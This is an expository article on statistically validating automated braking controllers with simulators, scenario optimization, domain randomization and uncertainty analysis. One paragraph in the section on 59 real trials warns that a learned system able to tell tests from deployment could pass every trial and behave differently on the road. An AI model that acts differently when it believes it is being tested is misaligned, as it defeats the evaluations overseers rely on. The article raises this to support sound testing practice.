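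The gain depends on how often the simulator and reality disagree. Suppose the controller fails 5% of the time both in reality and in the simulator, and the two disagree in 1% of situations. With 200 real runs and no simulator, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is 1.5 percentage points. With 200 pairs and a very large M, it is 0.7 points, which would take 950 real runs without the simulator. But if the simulator's failures are independent of the real ones, the correction doubles the variance. Engineers can guard against this by multiplying Ŷ by a weight in both averages and estimating the best weight from the pairs. The variance is then 1 − r² times that of the real runs alone, where r is the correlation between Y and Ŷ, so a useless simulator adds only the small error from estimating the weight.

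The method works best when failures are common. For example, a robot arm might succeed at a task 70% of the time, and its simulator might have the same success rate but predict the wrong outcome in 15% of cases. The correlation between simulated and real outcomes is then about 0.64, and the best weight reduces the number of real runs needed by about 40%.

The saving in real runs disappears when failures are rare. Suppose that the simulated failure rate is zero and that the simulator and reality agree in all n pairs. The real failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, because a failure that occurs at this rate and that the simulator always misses has about a 5% chance of never appearing in n real runs. The same bound follows from n successful real runs alone. The correction narrows the error bars of an estimate, but it cannot rule out failures that the simulator does not contain.

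The M simulated situations must also have the same distribution as the real ones. If they come from P while the pairs come from the road, the correction removes the outcome error but not the frequency error. Engineers can avoid this by replaying recorded road situations in the simulator, if the recordings are a fair sample.

### Simulators that data can refute but not certify

Car makers have far more recordings of human drivers than trials of a new controller. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) shows that such recordings cannot, in general, validate a simulator. A digital twin is a simulator meant to predict how a real process will respond to different actions. The paper calls a twin interventionally correct if, for every starting state and every sequence of actions, its outputs have the same distribution as the outcomes those actions would really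 produce. A recording shows only the outcome of the actions someone actually took. If there is any chance that people acted differently from a given sequence, even an infinite number of recordings does not determine what that sequence would have led to.

People choose their actions for reasons the data may omit. A driver who sees a child near the kerb brakes hard, so the recordings of gentle braking come mostly from harmless episodes. A perfect simulator that applied gentle braking to every episode would produce more near-collisions than those recordings contain, and engineers might wrongly correct it. The child's presence is a confounder, a hidden common cause of both the hard braking and the risk of collision.

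Recordings still limit what the true failure rate can be. Suppose that drivers braked gently in 70% of the recorded episodes of one type, and that 4% of these gently braked episodes broke the safety margin. If everyone had braked gently, the share of breaches would have been at least 0.7 × 0.04 = 2.8%, if none of the other 30% had ended in a breach, and at most 32.8%, if all of them had. Apart from sampling error, a simulator that predicts 1% must therefore be wrong, but one that predicts 10% could be right. The width of this interval is always the share of recordings in which people acted differently, so confirming a failure rate below 5% from these bounds would require more than 95% of drivers to have braked gently. This reasoning goes back to the economist Charles Manski.

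The interval is nearly useless for long sequences of actions, since few recordings match a whole sequence. Cornish and colleagues narrow it by looking at subgroups defined by intermediate readings, in which people tend to act alike. A recording counts towards a subgroup if its readings fit the subgroup's definition up to the moment when its actions depart from the sequence. They prove that no method can get a tighter interval from the same data without further assumptions.

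Their case study examined Pulse, an open-source simulator of human physiology, using the records of 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They followed each patient for four hours, with 25 combinations of fluid and blood-pressure drug doses possible each hour. They used 5% of the patients to choose which hypotheses to test and the rest to test them. Of 1,442 hypotheses about 14 physiological quantities, they rejected 24 of 94 for chloride in the blood, 21 of 94 for sodium and smaller numbers for several other quantities. The chance of any false rejection was at most 5%. Pulse's values were too low for chloride and skin temperature and too high for sodium and glucose. Manski's original intervals, tested on the same patients, led to only one rejection for chloride and nine for sodium.

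Directly comparing simulated and recorded averages would have misled the researchers. In one pair of examples, Pulse matched the recorded bicarbonate levels more closely in the case the test rejected than in the case it did not. The rejections are reliable even with confounding, but a twin that passes every test may still be wrong. The procedure also assumes that patients after the test resemble those before it.

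Cornish and colleagues point to two situations in which certification becomes possible. In the first, someone chose the actions at random, as in a clinical trial. In the second, the process is deterministic given the recorded variables, as in some low-level engineering problems. The braking engineers can create the first situation by randomizing the braking command on a test track.

### What 59 real trials prove

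The engineers can also test the finished controller, which avoids relying on the simulator's accuracy. If the controller's real failure rate were above 5%, the chance of 59 independent successes would be below 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.9%. So 59 trials without a failure bound the failure rate at 5% with 95% confidence. If the engineers decide beforehand to tolerate one failure, they need 93 trials. With a confidence parameter of 10⁻⁶ instead of 0.05, they need 270 trials without a failure. The trials must be a random sample of the situations on the road, because trials on a dry track bound the failure rate only for dry tracks.

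At ε = 0.05 the simulator therefore adds little evidence. The paired method above needed 149 real runs to reach the same 5% bound at the same confidence as the 59 trials. However, a gap measured step by step may apply to many controllers, while the trials apply to only one. The simulator is mainly useful for finding a controller that will pass. A controller with a true failure rate of 3% passes all 59 trials only 17% of the time, compared with 55% at a failure rate of 1% and 94% at 0.1%.

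Using trials to predict deployment also requires that the controller behave the same way when it is not being tested. A learned system that can tell a test from deployment could pass all 59 trials and then act differently on the road. If it can recognise the simulator, even a million simulated scenarios would not rule this out.

At ε = 10⁻⁴, the direct check requires 29,956 trials without a failure. At ten minutes per trial, that is 208 days of uninterrupted testing, and any change to the controller means starting again. The engineers therefore need the simulator, but validating it by counting paired runs does not reduce the testing, because it takes about 30,000 pairs to show that the simulator misses a failure in fewer than one in 10,000 episodes.

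Only an assumption about the gap can reduce that number. Suppose the difference D looks normally distributed in 200 paired runs. The engineers can then estimate its standard deviation to within about 5% and tighten the margin by the mean plus 3.72 standard deviations, which a normal variable exceeds once in 10,000 runs. But 200 runs would contain on average only 0.02 values that far out, so the engineers cannot tell from them whether the normal curve still holds there. A wet brake disc or a blinded radar could produce a gap of several metres once in a thousand episodes, and the 200 runs would have an 82% chance of missing it.

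## Choosing a distribution over unknown operating conditions

A simulator can generate braking episodes at any level of grip, load, rain or traffic, but someone has to decide how often each level occurs. Many of these conditions have no records to draw from. For example, nobody has logged the loads that future owners will carry in a car not yet on sale. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018), which derives guarantees for robots in unfamiliar surroundings, calls specifying a distribution over real environments "extremely challenging" and assumes instead that the designer has example environments. A designer without examples has to specify the distribution P directly. Campi and Garatti allow for this by drawing scenarios from a "user-chosen probability".

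The guarantee is distribution-free, so it also holds for an invented P, with the same number of scenarios. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) warns that the guarantee covers most situations rather than all, which may be unacceptable where safety is critical. If the designer invented P, the weights they chose determine what counts as "most".

Suppose that a finished braking controller fails in 40% of wet runs and 1% of dry runs. If a share w of the runs is wet, its violation probability is

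V = 0.40w + 0.01(1 − w) = 0.01 + 0.39w.

The failure rate is 2.95% with 5% wet runs, which meets the 5% target, but 12.7% with 30% wet runs, even though the car, the road physics and the simulator are the same. The controller passes as long as w, the share of wet runs, stays below about 10.3%. A million simulated runs at w = 5% would determine the 2.95% to within a few hundredths of a percentage point but would not help estimate w. An engineer under pressure to release the car could turn a failure into a pass by writing 5% in place of 15%, and no check of the simulator's physics would expose the change.

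### When uniform sampling is the worst case

Engineers who don't know how operating conditions are distributed often sample evenly over the whole range, but the result depends on which quantity they sample evenly. Suppose the friction coefficient, which measures grip, lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Sampling it uniformly gives 17% of episodes a coefficient below 0.3. But stopping distance is inversely proportional to the friction coefficient, and sampling stopping distance uniformly gives 44% of episodes a coefficient below 0.3.

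Barmish and Lagoa (1997), in *The uniform distribution*, give a better argument for uniform sampling. They describe each uncertain quantity by its deviation qᵢ from a nominal value, known only to lie between −rᵢ and rᵢ. They then consider every distribution under which the deviations are independent and each has a density that is symmetric about zero and never increases away from zero. Suppose the set of combinations q for which the system meets its requirement is convex and symmetric, meaning that it contains −q whenever it contains q. Then the uniform distribution gives the lowest probability of success in the class. The 1997 paper proves this for a stability problem, and Lagoa and Barmish (2002), in *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*, state it generally as the uniformity principle.

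The proof has two steps. The first writes each symmetric, non-increasing density as a weighted average of uniform densities on intervals [−t, t], which correspond to horizontal slices of its graph. The probability of success under any distribution in the class is therefore a weighted average of the success rates on boxes centred on the nominal values, so it is at least the smallest of these rates. Lagoa and Barmish call this the truncation principle, and it holds whatever the shape of the good set. The second step requires the good set to be convex and symmetric. If all the intervals but one are fixed, a theorem on the volumes of slices through convex sets shows that the chance of success, given the remaining deviation, is symmetric and never rises as that deviation grows. Widening its interval adds values at which success is no more likely than at those already included, so the average cannot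 rise. Widening each interval in turn gives the uniform distribution on the full box, so no smaller box has a lower success rate.

The result does not hold for other failure sets. Suppose the car's load deviates from its nominal value by up to 500 kg in either direction, and the controller fails when the deviation is between 50 and 100 kg, perhaps because it switches between two settings there. Uniform sampling over the full range gives a failure rate of 10%. The class also permits a load distributed uniformly within 100 kg of nominal, which gives a failure rate of 50%. The good set here is symmetric but not convex. Lagoa and Barmish report a similar case, an amplifier circuit with two uncertain capacitors whose output must not exceed 96.3 volts. Uniform sampling gave a 69% chance of meeting the limit, while the worst distribution in the class gave about 49%.

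Their remedy, distributionally robust Monte Carlo simulation, searches for the worst box and samples uniformly from it. With two capacitors they could search a grid, but this becomes impractical with many parameters. *Fast Construction of Robustness Degradation Function* (2008) uses a version for densities that depend only on the overall size of the deviation. Engineers then need to vary only one radius and take the lowest success rate, with no condition on the requirement. They can instead check whether moving any deviation of a successful run back towards its nominal value ever causes a failure. If it never does, the uniform distribution is also the worst case. Some non-convex good sets meet this condition.

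For a car, the assumptions about the distribution are harder to accept than those about the failure set. Lagoa and Barmish take the distributional assumptions from manufacturing, where small errors are more common than large ones and equally likely in both directions. Road grip doesn't follow this pattern, because its distribution has one peak for dry roads and another for wet ones. Independence fails too, since rain both reduces grip and increases radar error. Suppose that the loss of grip and the radar error each range uniformly from −1 to 1, and that the car fails when their sum exceeds 1.5. If they are independent, the failure rate is 3.1%, and no other independent pair in the class has a higher rate. If they are always equal, the rate is 12.5%.

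Bai, Tempo and Fu, in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, justify the uniform distribution on a box by two other worst-case criteria. All of these results apply to evaluating an existing controller. Braking engineers who design θ* from uniform scenarios would still have to examine the failure set of θ*. The convexity of the scenario program does not help, because it applies to the parameters θ in a fixed situation, not to the set of situations in which a fixed θ succeeds.

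### Randomizing the simulator during training

For learned controllers, P is usually the distribution used in domain randomization, where the simulator draws new masses, friction values, delays or sensor errors for each training episode. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) contrasts this with the scenario approach, which fixes its samples at the start. A scenario program also requires success in every sampled situation, while domain randomization usually maximizes average performance. A controller trained on 5% wet roads can therefore accept more failures on wet roads in exchange for gentler braking on dry ones, and P determines how much those failures count in the average. The trained controller also has no certificate until engineers test it on fresh scenarios.

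In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025), Fujinami, Lee and colleagues bound the excess cost of controlling linear systems with unknown parameters. The bound contains a term proportional to the variance of the sampling distribution, weighted by the controller's sensitivity to each parameter, so a wider range raises it. A distribution with no spread minimizes the bound but lacks the protection that spread provides when data are scarce. They therefore sample uniformly from a confidence region around the estimated parameters. The region shrinks as experiments accumulate, and the excess cost falls in inverse proportion to their number, which is the best possible rate. A controller designed for the worst case in the region has a larger bound in the long run but may need fewer experiments before any bound applies.

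Recent experiments mostly show gains from some randomization and mixed results from more:

| Experiment | Narrow or no randomization | Intermediate | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot, error in forward speed (m/s) | 0.345 | 0.201 | 0.265 |
| Robot arm moving a banana to a plate, real successes in 10 trials | 1 (fixed position) | 5 (20 cm range) | 4 (30 cm range) |

The humanoid figures come from *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), where sideways speed and turning hardly changed with the range. The robot arm figures come from *AffordSim* (2026) and are for Pi 0.5, the most successful of the five models tested. The drop from five successes to four is a difference of one trial, and the wider ranges also came with more training data, up to 2,700 demonstrations compared with 300. The real objects lay within a 10 cm range,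 so training somewhat beyond the expected conditions appears to have helped.

*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) tested four widths of randomization range with several learning algorithms and found no steady improvement as the range widened. The best range depended on the task and the algorithm. In *GzDRL* (2026), a drone that balanced a pendulum scored 643 on average when trained with masses, inertias and motor delays that varied by up to 10%, compared with 440 when trained with fixed values. The 1,000 test episodes varied the same parameters, so the comparison measures performance within the randomized range, not transfer to a real drone.

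A scenario guarantee over the randomized range covers the next system that the randomizer draws, but the real road is not drawn that way. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) proves a guarantee of this kind for a new environment from the same unknown distribution as the sampled ones. Suppose engineers sample grip uniformly between 0.1 and 0.9, and the controller fails whenever grip is below 0.14. Its violation probability is 5%, but on a road where grip is 0.12 all winter, it fails every time, even though the range includes 0.12. Good average performance over a range therefore does not imply good performance on every system in it, although *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) asserts that the policy will be able to perform if the range covers the true dynamics. *Physical AI* (2026)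 notes that covering the true value is of little use if P puts almost no probability near it. The same problem arises for parameters that are fixed but unknown, such as the brake delay of one car.

A stronger guarantee for the one real system is possible if the controller learns about it while operating. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), Chen, Hu and colleagues assume that the real system is one of the simulators in the randomized set. The controller can use its memory of earlier steps to identify which one. Under further conditions, its total extra loss compared with the best controller for the real system grows at most like the square root of the episode's length, so the extra loss per step shrinks towards zero. One condition is that the system can get from any state to any other in bounded expected time. Without it, the extra loss can grow in proportion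 to the episode's length. A car cannot return from a collision, so the condition fails in the case that the braking engineers care about.

### Fitting the range to logged data

Engineers who have some recordings can use them to set the range, an approach called offline domain randomization. A well-known example is *DROPO* (2022), by Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki. The method starts from a guess at the mean and variance of each simulator parameter. For each recorded step, it puts the simulator in the recorded state and replays the recorded action under many parameter draws, which gives a set of predicted next states. It then adjusts the means and variances to make the recorded next states as likely as possible, and training uses the fitted parameter distribution.

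Tiboni and colleagues tested this method on a simulated one-legged robot. With a correct simulator, the fit recovered the four masses and reduced their standard deviations to about 0.00001 kg. They then made the torso 1 kg too light in the simulator and did not let the method correct it. The fitted standard deviations of the other three masses increased to 0.67, 0.21 and 0.83 kg. Controllers trained on this distribution performed almost as well as one trained with the correct masses, while controllers trained on a single best-fitting set of masses did much worse. The wider distribution made the controllers more robust, but the true masses were fixed. A violation probability under the fitted distribution would therefore have been the share of this artificial variation that led to violations.

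They also tested their method on two real tasks. When a robot arm pushed an unevenly filled box, their controllers stopped the box as close as 2 cm from the target and consistently beat the alternatives. In a puck-sliding task, their method did not differ significantly from one that produces single estimates. Even in the pushing task, the fitted distribution was nearly a single point. The box's mass had a mean of 1.065 kg and a standard deviation of 0.00013 kg, and one coordinate of its centre of mass was at the limit of the search range. The success in pushing is therefore mainly evidence for estimating the parameters well, rather than for randomizing them.

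*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), by Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, proves that, as the log grows, the fitted distribution converges in probability to a point mass at the real system's parameters, and its variance goes to zero. This happens because the average log-likelihood is highest when the predicted distribution of next states equals the real one, and by assumption only the point mass achieves this. Convergence is almost sure under a further condition on how fast the likelihood can change with the fitted distribution.

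The theorems need several assumptions:

- The real system belongs to the simulator family, and its parameters do not change.
- The recorded transitions are independent and identically distributed. For convergence in probability, a stationary and ergodic log is enough, which roughly means that its statistics do not change over time and that one long recording reveals them.
- Every candidate distribution gives every recorded transition a density above some fixed positive number. This positivity condition rules out Gaussian noise, whose density has no positive lower limit. Fickinger and colleagues show that a weaker condition on how often very small densities occur suffices for convergence in probability.
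- The log contains enough variety to identify the parameters.

Gentle driving easily violates the last assumption. If a log contains no braking harder than 2 metres per second squared, the tyres never reach their limit on any road with a friction coefficient above about 0.2. Roads with coefficients of 0.3 and 0.9 then produce the same recordings, but an emergency stop at 6 metres per second squared is possible only on the road with a coefficient of 0.9. The fit then converges only to the set of distributions that explain the recordings equally well, and Fickinger and colleagues give no general bound on the size of this set. The theorems are also asymptotic, so they provide no error bar for a log of a given length.

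The assumption of constant parameters is the most restrictive one for a scenario guarantee. A car meets many levels of grip, and the engineers need to know how often each occurs. A method whose fitted variance goes to zero under its own assumptions is designed to find one true value, so offline fitting suits a fixed quantity, such as the mass of a particular robot, much better than one that varies, such as the weather.

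### Guarantees that do not depend on the mix

The engineers can avoid choosing w by certifying wet and dry roads separately. They draw independent samples of wet and dry scenarios and put both in the same program. With the dry scenarios held fixed, the theorem applies to the wet ones, and vice versa. If each condition gets half of β, each needs 781 scenarios. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, the controller then fails in at most 5% of wet runs and at most 5% of dry runs, and so in at most 5% of runs under any mixture of the two.

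This is also the worst case over all weights, because a weighted average never exceeds its largest term. If the engineers know something about the weights, they need fewer scenarios. For example, if they are sure that between 5% and 30% of runs are wet, they can sample with 24% wet runs. Each condition is then at most 1.25 times as common on the road as in the sample, and they can apply the density-ratio bound.

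| What the engineers know about the wet share | How they sample | Certified level | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 5% | 5% wet | 0.05 | 753 |
| It lies between 5% and 30% | 24% wet | 0.04 | 941 |
| Nothing | Half wet | 0.025 | 1,506 |
| Nothing | Separate samples | 0.05 for each | 1,562 |

The number of scenarios required rises with the number of conditions. Five factors with three levels each make 243 combinations, and a sample split evenly among them needs 182,887 scenarios for the guarantee to hold under any weighting of the combinations. A simulator can supply that many, but a test track cannot. The controller must also be safe in the rarest combination, so it will brake more harshly everywhere unless the car can recognise the condition and switch controllers. Each condition still needs its own distribution, since "wet" includes both a thin film of water and standing water.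 Even without a formal guarantee, separate failure rates for each condition are more informative than one average. *Physical AI* recommends reporting results for groups of conditions, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends testing on parameter settings held out of training.

The remaining option is to restrict where the controller may operate. In a warehouse, the operator can fix the floor surface, the speed limit and the maximum load, log the conditions that still vary, and sample from the log. On public roads, the engineers could permit automatic braking control only in the dry, which would reduce the failure rate in the example to 1%, but the car must then recognise wet roads. Suppose that 30% of runs are wet and the detector misses one wet run in ten. About 4.1% of the permitted runs are then wet, and the failure rate is 2.6% if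 the controller fails as often in the missed runs as in other wet runs. If the controller fails in every missed run, for example because the detector misses only films of water too thin to see, the failure rate is 5.1%.

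## Random variation, missing knowledge and the violation probability

Aleatory uncertainty is variation from one run to the next. For example, the vehicle ahead may brake hard on one trip and gently on the next. Epistemic uncertainty is missing knowledge about a fixed quantity. The delay before a particular car's brakes respond may be 0.1 or 0.3 seconds, and the engineers may not know which, but it is the same on every trip. Measuring the delay can remove this uncertainty, whereas collecting more traffic records only improves the estimate of how much drivers vary, without reducing the variation itself.

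*Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao et al., 2022) gives the example of a drone. Weather data can supply a probability distribution for the wind, but if we know only that the drone's mass lies between 0.75 and 1.25 kg, we don't know how likely each value is. Engineers often sample such quantities from a range anyway, as in domain randomization. The scenario theorem then bounds a single violation probability averaged over both wind and mass, and the same average can describe very different risks.

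### Two fleets with the same failure rate

Suppose there are two fleets of 1,000 cars, and each car makes 100 emergency stops. In the mixed fleet, 40 cars have a hidden fault that makes the controller fail at every stop, and the other 960 never fail. In the uniform fleet, every stop by every car has an independent 4% chance of failure. The pooled violation probability, which is the chance of failure at a random stop by a random car, is 4% in both fleets.

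| | Mixed fleet | Uniform fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled violation probability | 4% | 4% |
| Expected failures in 100,000 stops | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Owners with at least one failure in 100 stops | 4% | 98% |
| Chance that the second stop fails if the first succeeded | 0% | 4% |

A buyer who will make only one emergency stop has no reason to prefer either fleet. Over repeated use, almost every owner in the uniform fleet experiences a few failures, while a few owners in the mixed fleet experience a failure at every stop.

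The two fleets also need different recalls. If the manufacturer tests every car once, about 40 cars fail in either fleet. In the mixed fleet these are the faulty cars, and repairing them solves the problem. In the uniform fleet they are no worse than the rest, so the manufacturer has to change the controller in all 1,000 cars. No analysis of a single run from each car can tell the fleets apart, but testing the 40 failed cars again would, because all of them would fail again in the mixed fleet and only one or two in the uniform fleet.

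Whether an uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic can depend on whose uncertainty it is. The fault in the mixed fleet is random variation for the manufacturer, because 4% of its cars have it, but for each owner it is a fixed, unknown fact. If instead all cars share one part, and the engineers give a 4% probability that it is faulty, the uncertainty is epistemic for the manufacturer too. The pooled figure is still 4%, but either no car ever fails or every car fails at every stop.

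### A violation probability for each value of the unknown

Let ω be the unknown parameter, such as the brake delay, and let V(θ, ω) be the violation probability of controller θ when the parameter has the value ω. The pooled violation probability is the average of V(θ, ω) over ω. The nested form keeps the two kinds of uncertainty apart:

Pr_ω{V(θ, ω) ≤ ε} ≥ 1 − γ.

It requires the controller to fail in at most a share ε of its runs for all but a share γ of the parameter values. With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the uniform fleet meets the requirement. The mixed fleet doesn't, because 4% of its cars fail more than 5% of the time.

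A nested guarantee implies that the pooled probability is at most ε + γ. The reverse implication is much weaker. By Markov's inequality, the share of cars with a violation probability above ε is at most the pooled probability divided by ε, so a pooled 4% still allows up to 80% of the cars to fail more than 5% of the time. Garatti and Campi (2023), in *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization*, avoid pooling for this reason. If the violation probability is at most 0.1 for every possible problem, then the long-run failure rate is at most 0.1 in the real one, which a bound on the average over problems would not guarantee.

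For the nested form, the sample is the set of parameter draws. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) applies the scenario approach to Markov decision processes, which model a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend on the chosen actions. Here the probabilities also depend on parameters with an unknown distribution, and each scenario is one draw of all the parameters. Several thousand draws gave tight bounds on the probability that a requirement holds, and the number needed does not depend on how many states or parameters the model has. An example in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs* (2019) has one parameter, uniform between 0 and 1. The requirement holds when the parameter is between 0.13 and 0.525 or above 0.89, so it holds with probability 0.395 + 0.11 = 0.505 over draws of the parameter.

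For a fully specified model, software can calculate V(θ, ω) once ω is fixed. For a real car, it must be estimated from repeated runs, which adds another layer of sampling. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* handles both layers by learning an interval for each transition probability in every sampled environment and combining the two sources of error into one guarantee.

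When engineers test a finished controller, they can trade off the number of cars against the number of runs per car. Suppose they test n cars with m runs each and see no failure. If more than a share γ of all cars had a violation probability above ε, a random car would pass its m runs with probability at most 1 − γ + γ(1 − ε)^m, and all n cars would pass with probability at most the nth power of that bound. With ε = γ = 0.05, the engineers need the following numbers of cars and runs to bring this bound down to 10⁻⁶.

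| Runs per car | Cars | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,520 | 5,520 |
| 10 | 682 | 6,820 |
| 59 | 284 | 16,756 |
| Unlimited | 270 | |

Repeating runs on the same cars cannot reduce the number of cars needed below 270. If the engineers collect their 753 runs from ten cars, and 5% of all cars are faulty, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten is faulty and the runs contain no evidence of the fault. With 753 different cars, that chance is below 10⁻¹⁶. Runs of the same car share ω, so they are not independent, and the theorem does not apply with N = 753. The engineers could count each car as one scenario and require safety in all of its runs. But with ten scenarios, five tuned parameters and β = 10⁻⁶, the binomial sum gives an upper bound of about 96% on the chance that a new car fails at least once in the same number of runs, which is too weak to be useful.

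The engineers can also get the nested guarantee from the scenario program by certifying that the pooled probability is at most γε = 0.0025. This requires 15,053 scenarios, each with its own draw of ω.

### How to read β

ε and γ limit how often the controller fails on the road and in how many cars. β concerns only the luck of the sample and does not cover the possibility that P itself is wrong. If the engineers assume 5% wet runs and the true share is 30%, lowering β to 10⁻¹² only makes them more certain about the failure rate under 5% wet runs.

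β is also not the probability that the finished controller is unsafe. Once the engineers have solved the program, V(θ*) is a fixed number that nobody knows, so the uncertainty about it is epistemic. Garatti and Campi, in *Data-Driven Optimization via the Scenario Approach*, a set of slides, distinguish the perspectives of a seller and a buyer. A seller who certifies a million designs at β = 10⁻⁶, each from its own data, can expect at most about one of them to exceed its level. The buyer has one design from one data set, and wants to know how likely it is that this design exceeds its level. This requires a conditional risk assessment, which is a statement about the risk given what the data turned out to be.

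### Why a statement about one data set needs a prior

When the engineers solve the program, they learn the number of support constraints, h, which is often smaller than the number of decision variables, d. Replacing d with h in the binomial sum can give a bound on the violation probability that is far too low, as Garatti and Campi show by an example. The decision is the lowest point in the plane that satisfies 20 sampled constraints. With probability 0.9 a constraint is V-shaped, with its tip on a horizontal line, and with probability 0.1 it is U-shaped and lies lower down. Whenever the sample contains two or more Vs, the two outermost ones determine the solution and are the support constraints. There is a single support constraint only if at most one of the 20 constraints is a V. The solution then violates essentially all other V-shaped constraints, so its violation probability is at least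 90%, whereas the binomial sum with h = 1 would put it below 14% with 95% confidence.

This happens with probability 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁸, so it does not contradict the ordinary theorem. But someone who has seen one support constraint is already in the rare case. *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification* (Calafiore, 2026) proves a general version. For any sample size, any count of at least one support constraint and any level below 100%, there is a design rule whose violation probability exceeds that level whenever that count is observed. Therefore, no bound below 100% that is conditional on such a count can hold for all rules and distributions.

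The number of scenarios that determine a design can be uninformative about its violation probability, even in ordinary problems. Calafiore considers a design with two limits, each set at the largest of 20 sampled values of one of two independent quantities. Sometimes one scenario sets both limits, and otherwise two scenarios set one each. The average violation probability is 9.3% in both cases, although the formula for designs that are always determined by one scenario would give 4.8%.

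According to Calafiore, the missing information is how the probability of each count changes with the sample size. Engineers can sometimes calculate or bound these probabilities, or they can estimate them by repeating the whole design on simulated data. By his formula, estimating 100 of them to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 41,500 simulated designs at each sample size. The result then depends on the simulator being accurate.

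Garatti and Campi use a prior. A full prior would assign probabilities to all the distributions that the scenarios might come from, which is hopeless in most applications. They show that a prior on how the number of support constraints is distributed is enough. For any convex problem in which the support constraints alone determine the solution, the chance of seeing h support constraints together with a violation probability above ε is at most

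b = C(N, h)(1 − ε)^(N−h).

Dividing b by the prior probability of seeing h bounds the probability that the violation exceeds ε, given h. Their theorem gives a somewhat sharper bound. If the braking program has three support constraints, with N = 753 and ε = 0.05, b is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. If the engineers thought all six counts from 0 to 5 equally likely beforehand, the probability that their controller fails more than 5% of the time is at most about 8 × 10⁻⁹. If they had given three support constraints a one in a thousand chance, it would still be at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. The bound becomes uninformative only if the prior gives this count a chance of about one in a billion.

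In the example with Vs and Us, Garatti and Campi suppose that someone is almost sure that 90% of the constraints are Vs but gives a probability of 10⁻⁷ to there being none. After seeing only one support constraint, this person reaches practically the same conclusion as someone who was certain from the start that there were no Vs. The conclusion changes only if the prior probability of no Vs is comparable to 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁸, the chance of seeing only one support constraint when 90% of the constraints are Vs.

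The prior matters more in large problems. With 2,500 scenarios, 10 support constraints, 10 decision variables and a uniform prior, Garatti and Campi's bound gives 99.8% confidence that the violation probability is below 1%. With 1,000 decision variables, the confidence falls to 6%, because exactly 10 support constraints is then a rare outcome under the prior. Raising the threshold from 1% to 1.5% in the larger problem increases the confidence to 99.9%.

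They also tested the method on 68,040 images, each described by 25 measures of colour and texture. They took 500 images at random and computed the box with the smallest total edge length that contained all of them. This program had 50 decision variables and, for this sample, 13 support constraints. With a uniform prior, the probability that a new image lies outside the box was almost certainly below 7%, while the ordinary theorem with d = 50 gives about 12% at 95% confidence. They then repeated the experiment 10,000 times, kept the repetitions with 13 support constraints and measured how many of the remaining images lay outside each box. The results agreed with the bound. Across all the repetitions, the number of support constraints ranged only from 10 to 30, so the uniform prior described the problem poorly but still gave a valid answer.

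### Pooling, sets of distributions and worst cases

The engineers still have to decide how to treat an unknown such as the brake delay when they have no evidence of how likely each value is. They can choose a single prior and pool, which needs no repeated runs per parameter value. This gives the one number needed by someone who pays for each failure, since the expected cost is the same for the mixed and the uniform fleet. *PAC-Bayes Control* uses a pooled guarantee and, from 100 training environments, certifies an expected success rate of 77.6% with probability 0.99. That figure would be the same whether the robot succeeded 77.6% of the time in every environment, or always succeeded in 77.6% of environments and always failed in the rest. Pooling also hides the difference between a fault in 4% of cars and a 4% chance of a fault in all of them, and the number depends on a prior that may be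 a guess.

Another approach is to keep a set of distributions, called a credal set in work on imprecise probabilities. Chen and colleagues show that the worst-case expected loss over a credal set is the same as the one over an ambiguity set. Engineers who know only that between 1% and 10% of cars are faulty can then report a failure rate between 1% and 10%, without inventing a single figure. The range shows how much is known, and its upper end is a guarantee that holds for every distribution in the set. But someone has to choose the limits of the set, often with no better evidence than they would have had for a prior, and a wide set may give a bound too weak to support any decision.

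Badings, Romao and colleagues treat the noise as random and assume the worst case for the parameters. Their method divides the drone's positions and speeds into cells. For each sampled disturbance, it computes a box containing every state the drone could reach next with any allowed mass. The share of boxes entirely inside a cell gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching that cell, and the share of boxes that touch it gives an upper bound, each with a margin for sampling error. The method then picks the controller with the highest worst-case probability of reaching the goal safely.

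In their experiment, the drone had to cover a set distance within 12 steps without exceeding a speed limit. They made the random noise almost zero to isolate the effect of the unknown mass. When the true mass was at the edge of the assumed range, a controller designed for a mass of 1 kg fell short of its guaranteed success probability from 6% of the starting states. The robust controller met its guarantee from all of them, even when the mass was somewhat outside the range.

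The argument for this approach is that it requires no invented probabilities, and the guarantee holds for the one drone the operator owns. However, it ignores how rare a fault is. One faulty car in a million gives a worst-case failure rate of 100%, the same as if every car were faulty. The method of Badings, Romao and colleagues also requires linear models, and the number of cells grows quickly with the number of state variables. For a building with ten state variables, they had to treat each of the five rooms separately and count the heat from neighbouring rooms as another worst-case disturbance.

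Protecting the braking controller against the worst-case delay requires no extra scenarios. The engineers draw 753 traffic situations as before, but require the controller to be safe in each of them for every delay between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds. If the program is convex for each delay, it remains convex when the controller must be safe for all of them, and it still has five parameters, so the same theorem applies. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, the controller then fails in at most 5% of runs for any fixed delay in this range, provided that the delay does not change which situations the car meets. If a longer delay always makes a stop less safe, the engineers only need to check 0.3 seconds. Every car then brakes as if it had the slowest brakes, and the guarantee does not cover a car with a delay of 0.4 seconds.

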